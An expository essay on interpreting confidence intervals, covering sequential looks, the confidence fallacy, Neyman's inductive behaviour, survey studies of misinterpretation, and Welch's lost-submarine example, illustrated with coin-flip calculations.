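A researcher who needs only a few looks at the data can widen the interval less than a confidence sequence does. In a two-page note for doctors in 1974, McPherson showed that ten unadjusted looks raise a 5 per cent error rate to nearly 20 per cent, and that testing at 1.07 per cent each time brings it back to 5. The matching intervals extend about 2.55 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96. Gluud and Thorlund (2025) report in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* that such corrections became normal in clinical trials only after American and European regulators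 endorsed them in guidance from 1998. Researchers who use these corrections have to plan the looks in advance, whereas a confidence sequence allows any number.

That freedom matters most where data arrive continuously, as when a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) recommends a stopping rule for such tests, based on the same inequality as the coin's confidence sequence. The company may check the averaged likelihood ratio after every visitor, and if it rejects "no difference" only when the ratio reaches 20, its error rate stays at or below 5 per cent. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes another version for large samples. Its guarantee is approximate, like that of the Wald and Wilson intervals, but still holds when an analyst looks at the data to decide when to stop.

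## Why 95 per cent is not the probability that a calculated interval is right

Suppose the flipper plans ten flips, gets seven heads and calculates the interval [0.348, 0.933]. She knows that her procedure gives an interval containing θ at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever the coin. It seems natural to conclude that θ lies between 0.348 and 0.933 with a probability of at least 95 per cent. But what she knows about the procedure is

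P(L ≤ θ ≤ U) ≥ 0.95, whatever the value of θ,

and what she concludes is

P(0.348 ≤ θ ≤ 0.933) ≥ 0.95,

which does not follow from it.

Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this inference the "fundamental confidence fallacy". They find it in the work of experienced researchers as well as beginners. For example, Michael Masson and Geoffrey Loftus wrote in 2003 that "in the absence of any other information" there is a 95 per cent probability that the interval obtained includes the mean. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that such misreadings are common in every population studied.

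According to Morey and colleagues, treating 95 per cent as the probability that a calculated interval is right confuses what the flipper knew before she had the data with what she knows afterwards. Before the flips, she knew only that she would get one of eleven intervals, with at least a 95 per cent chance that it would contain θ. Now she knows which interval she got. The mistake is understandable, because she still can't tell whether that interval contains θ, and so she seems entitled to be 95 per cent certain that it does.

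### Putting numbers in place of the limits

In the statement about the procedure, the probability comes from the variation in L and U. Once 0.348 and 0.933 replace them, nothing in the formula varies. The probability that θ lies between 0.348 and 0.933 is then 1 if θ is, say, 0.5, and 0 if θ is 0.3.

The same substitution is obviously wrong with a die. The probability of rolling more than 3 is 50 per cent, but if the die lands on 2, nobody concludes that 2 has a 50 per cent chance of being more than 3. The mistake is harder to notice with a confidence interval because θ is still unknown after the flips.

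Neyman returned to this mistake forty years after his original paper. In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (Neyman, 1977), he wrote X for data still to come and x for the numbers observed, and he called the result of putting x in place of X "absurd". Suppose the limits come out as 1 and 3. If the true value is 5, the substitution gives a probability of 0.95 that 5 lies between 1 and 3, but the correct probability is 0. If the true value is 2, the correct probability is 1, but the substitution still gives 0.95.

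The statistician Andrew Gelman compares the substitution to a puzzle from logic. Abraham Lincoln was the 16th president of the United States. If the election of 1860 had gone differently, Stephen Douglas could have become the 16th president, but he could not have become Abraham Lincoln. Similarly, "the lower limit" refers to different numbers depending on how the coin lands, while 0.348 is a fixed number. The two are interchangeable in a sentence about what did happen, but not in a statement of coverage probability, which is about what might have happened.

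If θ is 0.7, the coverage of 98.9 per cent is an average over the possible numbers of heads, weighted by their probabilities, with a correct interval counted as one and an incorrect interval as zero. No single number of heads has a 98.9 per cent chance of giving a correct interval. For this coin, seven heads always gives a correct interval and three heads never does.

### Neyman's answer

In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, Neyman considered requiring that, given the observed sample, θ should lie between the calculated limits with a high probability, which is how the misreading interprets the 95 per cent. He thought people would expect this because Bayes' theorem had shaped their habits of thought. But he dropped the requirement because it contradicts the assumption that θ is a constant.

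He then imagined a statistician who has drawn her sample and calculated limits of 1 and 2, and he asked whether the probability that θ lies between them equals the confidence level. His answer was "obviously in the negative". The limits are numbers, and θ is a number as fixed as the thousandth decimal of π, so the probability can only be 0 or 1. He thought even these values were useless, because anyone who knew which was correct could say whether θ lies between 1 and 2.

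This refusal depends on interpreting probability as frequency. Neyman gave another example: under his theory, it makes no practical sense to ask how probable it is that the average income of Londoners in 1935 was between £100 and £300. He acknowledged that someone using Harold Jeffreys's theory, which allows degrees of belief, could draw on earlier economic knowledge to give an answer between 0 and 1. Anyone who gives such an answer has therefore either made a mistake or switched to a different theory of probability.

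Neyman also compared data already observed to a finished spin of a roulette wheel. Learning that the ball has stopped at number 1 doesn't help the wheel's owner guess how the gamblers have bet. Similarly, seeing seven heads does not by itself make the long-run success rate the probability that this interval is right.

Neyman recommended stating that θ lies between the calculated limits, here 0.348 and 0.933. In a 1941 passage that Morey and colleagues quote, he explained that the statistician need not believe this statement or even conclude that it is true. Her reasoning ended when she derived the procedure, and she now decides to behave as if she knew the statement to be true. In 1977 Neyman still described the last step as to "assert (or act on the assumption)" that θ is within the limits. He called this approach "inductive behavior", in contrast to Fisher's "inductive reasoning".

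Some statisticians found this unsatisfactory from the start. When Neyman presented his intervals in 1934, Arthur Bowley said the confidence might be a "confidence trick". In his view, we know only that either θ is within the limits or something improbable has happened. To weigh these possibilities, we need to judge how probable different values of θ were to begin with, and Neyman's method was supposed to avoid this.

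Bowley was right about what is missing, but simply treating the confidence level as the probability leads to contradictions. Neyman pointed out that two statisticians who use different procedures on the same data, at the same confidence level, might calculate limits of 1 and 3 and limits of 4 and 5. If each range had a 95 per cent probability of containing θ, the two probabilities would add up to 190 per cent. (Neyman's advice to someone who employs both statisticians was to learn a little about the long-run properties of their procedures and then choose.)

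Overlapping intervals can cause the same trouble. In Neyman's exercise with two random draws between 0 and θ, both of his rules have exactly 75 per cent coverage. For draws of 0.1 and 1.9, one rule gives [1.9, 3.8] and the other gives [1.33, 4], so the first interval lies inside the second. If each had a 75 per cent probability of containing θ, θ would have no chance of being between 3.8 and 4, yet a θ of 3.9 could easily produce these draws.

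### A count with a million coins

To see how far the confidence level can be from the share of correct intervals, suppose we know θ for every coin in a population of 1,024,000. One in a thousand has two heads, so 1,024 coins have θ = 1, and the other 1,022,976 are fair, with θ = 0.5. Somebody flips each coin ten times and calculates its Clopper–Pearson interval.

A fair coin gives ten heads once in 1,024 attempts on average, so about 999 of the fair coins do so, along with all 1,024 two-headed coins. The table gives the expected number of coins for every result.

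| Heads in ten flips | Fair coins | Two-headed coins | Interval | Share of intervals that contain θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 0 | 0 to 0.308 | 0% |
| 1 | 9,990 | 0 | 0.003 to 0.445 | 0% |
| 2 to 8 | 1,000,998 | 0 | seven intervals, all containing 0.5 | 100% |
| 9 | 9,990 | 0 | 0.555 to 0.997 | 0% |
| 10 | 999 | 1,024 | 0.692 to 1 | 51% |
| All results | 1,022,976 | 1,024 | | 97.9% |

The procedure meets Neyman's requirement, and 1,002,022 of its intervals, or 97.9 per cent, are correct. But someone who picks up one of the 2,023 coins that gave ten heads and says that θ is between 0.692 and 1 is right only 51 per cent of the time. The interval is always wrong after nine heads, because every coin that gave nine heads is fair, and always right after seven. The proportion of correct intervals is not 95 per cent in any of these three groups.

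The 51 per cent depends on how many two-headed coins there are. If p is their share of all the coins, the share of correct intervals after ten heads is

p / (p + (1−p)/1024).

| Share of two-headed coins | Correct intervals after ten heads | Correct intervals overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97.9% |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 97.9% |
| One in a thousand | 51% | 97.9% |
| One in a hundred | 91% | 97.9% |
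| One in two | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The share of intervals that are right after ten heads would be 95 per cent only if about one coin in 55 had two heads. The overall share never falls below 97.9 per cent, whatever the mixture, so Neyman could promise a long-run success rate without knowing anything about the coins. To give a success rate for one particular result, such as ten heads, he would have needed to know the mixture.

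Seven heads can also give an interval that is always wrong. If every coin in the population had θ = 0.3, about nine in a thousand would give seven heads, and the interval [0.348, 0.933] would miss 0.3 for all of them. Overall, 98.9 per cent of the intervals would still be correct.

Philosophers call the set of cases in which we count a frequency the *reference class*. In the mixed population, 97.9 per cent of all intervals are correct, but only 51 per cent of those calculated from ten heads are. Both are genuine frequencies, but someone whose coin has just landed heads ten times should normally use the second, because it takes account of what she has seen. If she drew the coin at random from this population, θ would itself be random, and even Neyman would have allowed her to say that there is a 51 per cent probability that the coin has two heads.

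The population is artificial, and most people who calculate a confidence interval have no such list of coins. Without one, they don't know the share of correct intervals after ten heads, and not knowing it is no reason to put it at 95 per cent.

### What the flipper can say

The flipper can always say that, if the flips meet the binomial assumptions, her procedure will in the long run give an interval containing θ at least 95 per cent of the time. This is accurate, but it isn't specific to her result of seven heads.

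She can also say which values of θ the test behind the interval does not reject. Greenland and colleagues describe the values inside the interval as more compatible with the data than those outside, provided the model is correct. *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science* (Rafi and Greenland, 2020) proposes renaming confidence intervals "compatibility intervals" for this reason. It measures the compatibility of each candidate value by its p-value, so this interpretation does not require assigning probabilities to values of θ.

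To make p-values easier to interpret, they convert them into runs of heads. A p-value of 0.25 is as surprising as getting two heads in a row from a fair coin, and a p-value of 0.125 is as surprising as three in a row. In general the number of heads, which they call the S-value, is −log₂(p). The usual cut-off of 0.05 corresponds to only 4.3 heads in a row. For seven heads in ten, using the p-values that match the Clopper–Pearson interval (twice the smaller tail, up to a maximum of 1), we get:

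| Candidate θ | p-value | Equivalent run of heads | In the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.021 | 5.6 | no |
| 0.34 | 0.044 | 4.5 | no |
| 0.35 | 0.052 | 4.3 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.344 | 1.5 | yes |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.140 | 2.8 | yes |
| 0.95 | 0.023 | 5.4 | no |

The values 0.34 and 0.35 are on opposite sides of the lower limit, but the evidence against them differs by only about a quarter of a coin toss. The data are much more compatible with 0.7 than with 0.35, although both values are inside the interval.

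Rafi and Greenland show how this reading can prevent mistakes. Their example is a study that compared autism rates in children whose mothers had filled antidepressant prescriptions during pregnancy with rates in children whose mothers had not. The ratio of the rates was 1.61, with an interval from 0.997 to 2.59. Because the interval just includes 1 (equal rates), the researchers declared that there was no association. But the p-value is 0.0505 for a ratio of 1 and 0.373 for a ratio of 2. The data are therefore much more compatible with a doubled rate than with equal rates, although neither p-value shows whether the drugs caused the difference.

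Compatibility is a weak property. Rafi and Greenland note that any data are compatible with the explanation that somebody made them up, however implausible that is. In the mixed population of coins, a θ of 0.9 is compatible with seven heads even though no coin in that population has that value. When the interval excludes 0.5 after ten heads, the coin may well still be one of the 999 fair ones. Greenland and colleagues therefore warn against treating values outside the interval as refuted.

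A third option is to say that she is "95 per cent confident" that θ lies between 0.348 and 0.933, though this wording is disputed. In the comments on Gelman's blog post *Problematic interpretations of confidence intervals*, the mathematician Russ Lyons objected to a survey that had counted such a sentence as an error. He argued that "confidence" in statistics just means that the procedure succeeds 95 per cent of the time, which is why statisticians use a different word from "probability". He cited a textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves, which explains that the word is a reminder that the chances are in the sampling procedure.

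Gelman replied that "confident" already has a meaning in English. Some procedures with 95 per cent coverage occasionally give an empty interval, and it would be odd to be 95 per cent confident that a number lies in an empty interval. He accepted that the phrase "95 per cent confident" is fine in many simple problems. Rafi and Greenland object to it more strongly, because they think it encourages the confusion with probability that it was meant to avoid.

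Lyons's usage is consistent, and it does no harm among people who know the technical meaning. But a reader who doesn't know it can't tell from the sentence that the 95 per cent applies to the procedure, so the flipper would do better to say so. Changing the label may not help much on its own. Rafi and Greenland concede that there is little evidence that any proposed reform, including theirs, improves how researchers report results.

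### Is "it covers or it doesn't" too strict?

Teachers often sum up Neyman's position by saying that a calculated interval either contains the parameter or doesn't, and that no other probability statement about it is allowed. Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, argues that this rule is too strict because 0 and 1 are legitimate probabilities for a calculated interval but not the only ones.

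His first argument is an analogy with medical tests. A patient with a cough and a fever tests positive for flu. The test detects 75 per cent of flu cases (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 98 per cent of people without flu (its specificity). If 10 per cent of such patients have flu, the probability that this patient has it is

(0.75 × 0.10) / (0.75 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90) = 0.81.

The patient already either has flu or doesn't, just as an interval either contains θ or doesn't. A doctor who followed the strict rule would have to withhold the 81 per cent, although she needs it to choose a treatment. Since nobody wants doctors to withhold it, Lee concludes that a probability between 0 and 1 can apply to something that has already happened but that nobody has observed.

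This conclusion is correct, and the two-headed coins support it too, since 51 per cent is a legitimate probability for a coin that has already landed. But the analogy relies on Lee's assumption that the prevalence is 10 per cent. With the same test and a prevalence of 1 per cent, the answer would be 27 per cent, and with a prevalence of 50 per cent it would be 97 per cent. The equivalent for coins is the share of coins with each value of θ, which the flipper does not know. Neyman designed his method for people without this information.

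Lee's other thought experiments also rely on knowing how often each possible outcome occurs. In one, a cat eats a treat from a box in which 75 per cent of the treats are seafood-flavoured. In another, a machine fills 90 per cent of the chocolate truffles it makes.

Taken further, the medical analogy counts against using the confidence level as the probability that a calculated interval is right. At a prevalence of 10 per cent, the flu test gives the correct result for 95.7 per cent of all patients. This overall success rate corresponds to a procedure's coverage. But the doctor tells a patient with a positive test that the result has an 81 per cent chance of being right, not 95.7 per cent, because she takes the result into account.

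Lee's second argument is mathematical. The model that gives a procedure its 95 per cent coverage also gives each calculated interval a probability of 0 or 1 of containing θ, once we take all the data into account. The 95 per cent is the average of those zeros and ones over all possible data, so the two probabilities differ only in how much information we use. The 95 per cent is still a probability in the model after the coin lands. Someone who reports only the 0 or 1 has therefore chosen to use the most detailed information, and she can't say which of the two it is unless she knows θ.

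All of this is true, but it doesn't show which probability the flipper should report after seven heads. The model includes an average probability over all results and a separate probability for each one. To use the average after seven heads, she would have to ignore what she has seen.

Lee tries to close this gap by imagining that the experiment goes on for ever. When data have only a limited number of possible results, as coin flips do, each result will almost certainly recur infinitely often, so the interval [0.348, 0.933] will come up again in some later set of ten flips. Under the model, that later set has the same coverage as any other, even though the flipper already knows its limits. Lee infers that knowing the limits does not force the probability to be 0 or 1.

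The inference fails because the flipper does not know in advance which later set will give seven heads. Before she flips, the coverage applies to each set. If she afterwards picks out all the sets that gave seven heads, they share the same interval and the same θ, so the intervals are either all correct or all wrong. The interval [0.348, 0.933] is correct every time it recurs if the coin has θ = 0.7, and wrong every time if θ = 0.3. In the endless repetition that Lee describes, this interval is therefore correct with a frequency of 0 or 1, as Neyman said it would be.

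Lee proposes a softer rule, which uses information from the data only when it reduces uncertainty about whether the interval contains θ and otherwise keeps the original probability. In a companion paper, *Confidence as Forecast* (2026), he treats that probability as a forecast. Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, agree that conditioning on the full data is uninformative, since it gives a probability of 0 or 1 and nobody knows which. But they apply the confidence level to an observed interval only if no feature of the data shows that the coverage is consistently higher or lower than the stated level.

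The softer rule is also hard to apply to the coin, because there is no single original probability to keep. The coverage varies with θ, and the flipper knows only that the coverage is at least 95 per cent.

Lee's argument is stronger when many intervals are involved. If a laboratory has just calculated 1,000 intervals and somebody asks how many are correct, "about 950" is a sensible answer when the coverage is exactly 95 per cent, yet the strict rule would forbid it. One of the 1,000, picked at random, also has a 95 per cent chance of being correct, as long as nobody looks at the numbers in the interval. Lee himself recommends viewing a calculated interval as one of many that the procedure could have given, without attaching any particular numerical values to it.

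That condition gives up most of what people want from the misreading. Defenders of a similar interpretation had suggested that people who give an interval a 95 per cent probability might be treating it as a random member of a large set. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues replied in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2015) that this merely restates the definition of a confidence interval and implies nothing about where the parameter lies. The flipper can say that at least 95 per cent of intervals like hers are correct if "like hers" means "from the same procedure". If it means "calculated from seven heads", the share depends on which coins people flip and can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

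## How students and researchers read confidence intervals

Hoenig and Heisey wrote in 2001 that reading confidence intervals as probability statements about the parameter was "surely prevalent" among researchers, but they cited no data. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues tested the claim in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2014) by giving psychologists and psychology students a one-page questionnaire.

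The questionnaire describes a fictitious Professor Bumbledorf, who runs an experiment and reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for the mean. Respondents marked six statements as true or false, where "false" meant that the statement did not follow logically from the professor's result. The instructions said that all, several or none of the statements might be correct. Hoekstra and colleagues considered all six false. The table shortens the statements and gives the share of each group that marked each one true.

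| Statement | First-year students | Master students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The probability that the mean is above 0 is at least 95% | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| 2. The probability that the mean is 0 is below 5% | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| 3. The null hypothesis that the mean is 0 is likely to be incorrect | 73% | 68% | 86% |
| 4. There is a 95% probability that the mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 58% | 50% | 59% |
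| 5. We can be 95% confident that the mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| 6. In repeated experiments, the mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 in 95% of cases | 66% | 79% | 58% |
| Average number marked true | 3.51 | 3.24 | 3.45 |

The first four statements assign probabilities to a fixed parameter or a hypothesis, and the last two attach the 95 per cent to the numbers 0.1 and 0.4 instead of to the procedure. Statement 6 is close to the correct statement that 95 per cent of the intervals from repeated experiments contain the mean.

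Eight first-year students, three researchers and no master students marked all six statements false. Respondents also rated their statistical experience from 1 to 10. The correlation between this rating and the number of statements they accepted was 0.04, so experience made almost no difference in the sample. The 99 per cent interval for the correlation ran from −0.20 to 0.27, so a modest benefit from experience is still possible.

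Later papers disagree about how many people took part in the study by Hoekstra and colleagues. The method section lists 442 first-year students, who had not yet studied statistical inference, 34 master students, who had, and 120 researchers, from doctoral students to faculty. That makes 596 people, or 594 after the team removed two researchers with incomplete or contradictory answers. The abstract leaves out the master students and lists only "120 researchers and 442 students", a total of 562. Kingston, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Do undergraduate psychology statistics textbooks make connections to their underlying epistemological basis?*, repeat the lower count. The omission matters little for the averages, because 34 people give only a rough average, with a 99 per cent interval from 2.40 to 4.07.

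### Could some of the statements be true?

Miller and Ulrich (2016), in *Interpreting confidence intervals*, argued that respondents might have accepted some of the statements because they understood "probability" in another common and legitimate sense. On their account, someone who is 95 per cent confident in a statement treats it as a random draw from a population of statements, 95 per cent of which are true, and has no other basis for judging it. They added that mathematical statisticians had used wording like statement 5 in textbooks and surely understand confidence intervals.

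Morey and colleagues replied that the difficulty lies in the reference class, not in the word "probability". Suppose the professor tested ten people and got a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.21, which gives the interval [0.1, 0.4]. He then learns from a reliable source that the standard deviation in the whole population is 0.15. His sample standard deviation is 1.4 times that, which made his interval unusually wide, and 99.8 per cent of intervals from samples with this overestimate contain the population mean. His statement therefore belongs to one set of statements of which 95 per cent are true and to another of which 99.8 per cent are true.

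Morey and colleagues replaced "probability" with a nonsense word to show that this does not depend on what "probability" means. If we call an interval "95 per cent bunky" because 95 per cent of such intervals are correct, we must also call this one 99.8 per cent bunky. Miller and Ulrich could answer that the professor now has another basis for judging his statement, which their reading excludes. But he had one before anybody told him anything, because he can see how wide his interval is, and wide intervals of this type contain the mean more often than narrow ones.

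Morey and colleagues found that one textbook author, DeGroot, later dropped the wording. The fourth edition of his book, written with Schervish, warns that such an interpretation "is not safe in general".

They also re-examined the questionnaires. Respondents who read the statements as Miller and Ulrich suggest should accept the first five and reject the sixth. Seven of the 151 master's students and researchers did so. The most common pattern, at 11 per cent, was to accept all six. The next, at 9 per cent, was to accept only statement 6, which nobody in the dispute defends. Many answers were inconsistent with each other. Statement 4 implies statement 1, whatever "probability" means, because every value between 0.1 and 0.4 is above 0, but only 51 per cent of those who accepted statement 4 also accepted statement 1.

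This makes it hard to believe that many respondents had Miller and Ulrich's reading in mind. It gives weaker support to Morey and colleagues' conclusion that respondents severely misunderstand confidence intervals, because people who are guessing also contradict themselves.

### Misconceptions and guesses

Someone who answered the questionnaire by flipping a fair coin for each statement would accept three of the six on average, and would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting a perfect score by marking all six false. We would expect about seven perfect scores among 442 such people, and there were eight among the first-year students, who knew nothing about confidence intervals.

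García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana objected that the design could not separate misconceptions from guesses. Respondents had to answer every item, with no "I don't know" option, and because the list contained no true statements, every "true" counted as a misinterpretation. A list of true statements would have made the same first-year students look well informed. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana also objected to statement 3, which 86 per cent of the researchers accepted. A population mean is hardly ever exactly 0, so the null hypothesis is likely to be incorrect whatever the interval is.

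They repeated the survey at the Complutense University of Madrid with 313 first-year and 158 master's students, and added two statements that they considered correct. Statement 7 gave a probability of 0.95 that the claim "The true mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4" is true. Statement 8 described the data as compatible with the mean lying in that range. After the master's students finished, the researchers asked them, without prior warning, to mark every item they would rather have skipped, and collected these second answers from 144 of them.

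The first-year students accepted the two added statements and the original six at about the same rate, roughly 65 per cent, so their answers mainly reflect a readiness to say "true". The master students leaned somewhat more towards the added statements, but many of them had been guessing. Of the 144, 18 would have preferred to answer none of the eight items, only 15 stood by all their answers, and 87 withdrew their answer to statement 3.

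García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana concluded that misinterpretation is less widespread than Hoekstra and colleagues had claimed. The guesses weaken the original result, but the evidence that the remaining students understood confidence intervals is thin. After the researchers removed the answers that students had withdrawn, acceptance rose for both true and false statements, and they saw no noticeable difference between the two kinds when they compared individual items. They suggest that knowledgeable students found a correct reading for the ambiguous statements. That cannot explain why students accepted statement 6, which the researchers themselves call incorrect. They attribute that error to a more basic belief that the population mean varies.

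Their comparison also depends on whether statement 7 is correct. They defend it by imagining all the claims the procedure could produce, 95 per cent of which are true, and compare the professor's claim to a ticket in a raffle that is never drawn. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review published by Per Lytsy and colleagues in November 2026, lists it among the disputed survey items because the statement gives a fixed parameter a probability of 0.95 after the interval is known.

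The objection seems right. The claim "The true mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4" is true exactly when the mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4, so statements 7 and 4 give the same probability to the same thing, and on Neyman's theory both are incorrect. That leaves one correct item on the list, which García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana admit is vague and which does not mention the confidence level. One such item is too little to show that students prefer correct interpretations.

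### Two larger samples from China

Lyu, Peng and Hu (2018), in *P-Value, Confidence Intervals, and Statistical Inference*, gave a Chinese translation of the original six statements to 362 psychology students and researchers, and 93 per cent accepted at least one. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond psychology*, gave 1,479 people from many fields four false statements, including versions of statements 4 and 6. About half saw an interval from 0.1 to 0.4, and the rest saw one from −0.1 to 0.4, which includes zero. Again 93 per cent made at least one error, with little difference between the two intervals or between fields.

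These figures look worse than they are, because people who flipped a coin for every answer would make at least one error 98 per cent of the time with six statements and 94 per cent with four. A rate of 93 per cent shows that few respondents had a firm grasp of the theory, but we can't tell from it whether the others held a particular wrong belief or had no view at all.

In *Beyond psychology*, respondents rated how sure they were of each answer from 1 to 5, and the average was above 3.8 for every statement. People who knew they were guessing would presumably have given lower ratings, so many of the errors were probably sincere.

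Neither sample was random. Of the 4,206 people who started the larger survey, 2,727 gave up before the end. Lyu and colleagues suspect that those who finished were unusually interested in statistics. If so, the error rate among scientists in general would be even higher. In the smaller study, Lyu, Peng and Hu report that the questionnaire has low reliability, partly because each of its six statements tests a different aspect of understanding. The number of errors a person makes is therefore a poor measure of how well they understand confidence intervals.

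### How often a repeat falls inside the first interval

Another error is to believe that about 95 per cent of the means from repeat studies will fall inside the original 95 per cent interval. For repeats of the same size, the correct figure is 83.4 per cent. Geoff Cumming and colleagues found this belief among the roughly 740 researchers they questioned in psychology, behavioural science and medicine.

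To see where this number comes from, let M₁ be the mean in the first study, M₂ the mean in the repeat, and s the standard error of each. We assume that the samples are large enough for the normal distribution to apply. The first interval is M₁ ± 1.96s, and it contains M₂ if

|M₂ − M₁| ≤ 1.96s.

Both means vary around the true mean, and they do so independently, so their variances add up. The difference M₂ − M₁ has variance s² + s² = 2s² and standard deviation √2 s. Measured in these units, the limit is

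1.96s / (√2 s) = 1.96/√2 = 1.386,

and a normal quantity lies within 1.386 standard deviations of its centre with probability 0.834.

The confidence level is higher because it concerns the distance from M₁ to the fixed true mean. A very large repeat would land almost exactly on the true mean, so the first interval would contain its result nearly 95 per cent of the time. For a repeat four times the size of the original, the figure is 92 per cent. An interval would have to be √2 times as wide to contain the results of 95 per cent of equal-sized repeats. For a poll, this would raise a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points to about 4.4.

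Like coverage, the 83.4 per cent is an average over all possible first studies. If M₁ equals the true mean, 95 per cent of repeat means will fall inside the interval, but if M₁ is 1.96 standard errors from the true mean, only about half will. A researcher does not know how far her M₁ is from the true mean.

With ten flips of a coin, the figures differ because the Clopper–Pearson interval is wider than it needs to be for 95 per cent coverage. For a fair coin, the interval from one set of ten flips contains θ 97.9 per cent of the time and the share of heads in the next set 88 per cent of the time. If the first set gave seven heads, the interval is [0.348, 0.933]. The share in the next set falls inside it if that set gives four to nine heads, which happens 83 per cent of the time with a fair coin.

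### The shape and width of an interval

Some students misunderstand how the width of an interval depends on its confidence level. In *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students’ Intuitions When Interpreting CIs*, Kalinowski, Lai and Cumming (2018) showed intervals to 101 students, most of them postgraduates, and asked them to adjust the width to suit a different confidence level. A quarter made the 95 per cent interval narrower than the 80 per cent one. It has to be wider, because with the same data, a procedure can only contain the parameter more often if it gives wider intervals. Kalinowski and colleagues cite a rate of 73 per cent for the same mistake among first-year undergraduates.

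They also asked how likely points in and around an interval were to be the true mean. The question has no useful answer on a strict frequency reading, but we can answer it in terms of likelihood. For a normally distributed mean, the likelihood peaks at the centre of the interval and falls smoothly to about 15 per cent of its peak at the limits, with no sudden drop there. When the students chose from six drawings, 31 per cent picked one that showed all values inside the interval as equally likely.

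The results depended heavily on the form of the question. In the multiple-choice tasks, 39 per cent of responses departed from the correct shape, compared with 85 per cent when students rated the points one by one. Error rates from surveys of this kind therefore depend partly on how the questions are asked.

### Using intervals without being able to define them

A researcher might fail Bumbledorf's test and still draw sensible conclusions from an interval, so some studies have compared what people conclude from intervals with what they conclude from significance tests. Fiona Fidler found that 39 per cent of Australian students who saw the result of a significance test took a non-significant result to mean "no effect", compared with 13 per cent who saw a confidence interval.

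Lyu, Peng and Hu used a problem that Coulson and colleagues had devised, in which two fictitious trials compare a new insomnia treatment with the current one. The average advantage is 3.61 in the first trial, with an interval from 0.61 to 6.61, and 2.23 in the second, with an interval from −1.41 to 5.87. Only the first result is statistically significant, but sampling error could easily explain the difference between the two estimates. Respondents saw the results either as intervals or as significance tests. About a third of those who saw intervals agreed that the trials were broadly consistent, compared with fewer than one in five of those who saw tests.

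Intervals helped, though most people who saw them still did not agree. In the original study of 330 published researchers by Coulson and colleagues, 94.7 per cent of those who interpreted the intervals without mentioning significance recognised that the two results were similar, compared with 40 per cent of those who mentioned it. The researchers chose how to read the intervals, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the two groups of researchers. Lyu and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether intervals lead to better conclusions because people understand them or because they misunderstand them in a helpful way.

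### The systematic review and its list of faulty questions

Lytsy and colleagues found 55 studies, published between 1963 and 2024, of how people interpret p-values, significance tests and confidence intervals. About 12 studies, with over 5,700 participants, covered confidence intervals. More senior people did not consistently make fewer errors. In American surveys, medical residents, plastic surgery residents and nursing faculty answered between 12 and 46 per cent of questions about confidence intervals correctly. Lytsy and colleagues saw no obvious decline in misconceptions over time, although debate about statistical methods has intensified since about 2015.

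Lytsy and colleagues did not combine the results into an overall error rate, because the questions and the groups differed too much. Many surveys also had low or unknown response rates. They expect people who know more about statistics to be more willing to take part, so the published error rates may be too low.

Some survey questions were faulty. In a 1999 survey of 707 pharmacists and pharmacy students, Ferrill and colleagues scored as correct the statement that an interval estimates where the true mean "is likely to reside". Bezzina and Saunders asked academics whether a confidence interval is a statement about the unknown population parameter, and scored "true" as correct. Lytsy and colleagues call this statement ambiguous, because the confidence level belongs to the procedure.

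In a survey of Greek medical residents, Msaouel and colleagues asked about a relative risk, the ratio of the risks in two groups, with a confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.45. They counted it correct to say that the true relative risk has a 95 per cent likelihood of falling between those limits. This is the same misreading that Hoekstra and colleagues scored as an error in statement 4. Lytsy and colleagues allow that it may have been the best of the four options, in which case a resident who understood the theory had no correct answer to choose.

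## When the data show that an interval is better or worse than its level

A rule can have 95 per cent coverage without using any data from the coin. Suppose a statistician draws a random number and uses it to report the interval from 0 to 1 with 95 per cent probability, and an empty interval otherwise. Her interval contains θ 95 per cent of the time for every coin, so her rule is a confidence procedure by Neyman's definition. Yet nobody who sees the interval should be 95 per cent sure that it contains θ, because the interval from 0 to 1 certainly does and the empty one certainly doesn't.

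Morey and colleagues describe a similar rule for two measurements. If the first is larger than the second, the interval contains every number, and otherwise it is empty, so its level is 50 per cent. Neyman had grounds for rejecting such rules, because their intervals contain every false value as often as the true one. But some procedures that do well by his standard have a milder form of the same fault, because the data can still show that an interval is much more or much less reliable than its level.

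### The lost submarine

Morey and colleagues' main example is based on a 1939 paper by the statistician B. L. Welch. A submarine 10 metres long has lost contact with its support ship. Its rescue hatch is exactly halfway along the hull, and the rescuers have one chance to drop a line to it. They see two bubbles, which rose independently from random points on the hull. Here θ is the position of the hatch, in metres along a line on the surface.

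The stretch between the two bubbles, called the *span*, is a 50 per cent confidence interval for θ. Each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so both come from the left a quarter of the time and both from the right another quarter. The hatch is between them the other half of the time.

Suppose the bubbles appear at 1 and 1.5 metres. The hatch is at most 5 metres from each of them, so it must be between −3.5 and 6. The span between the bubbles covers only half a metre of that 9.5-metre range. If the bubbles appear at 0.5 and 9.5 metres instead, the hatch must be between 4.5 and 5.5, and the span is certain to contain it.

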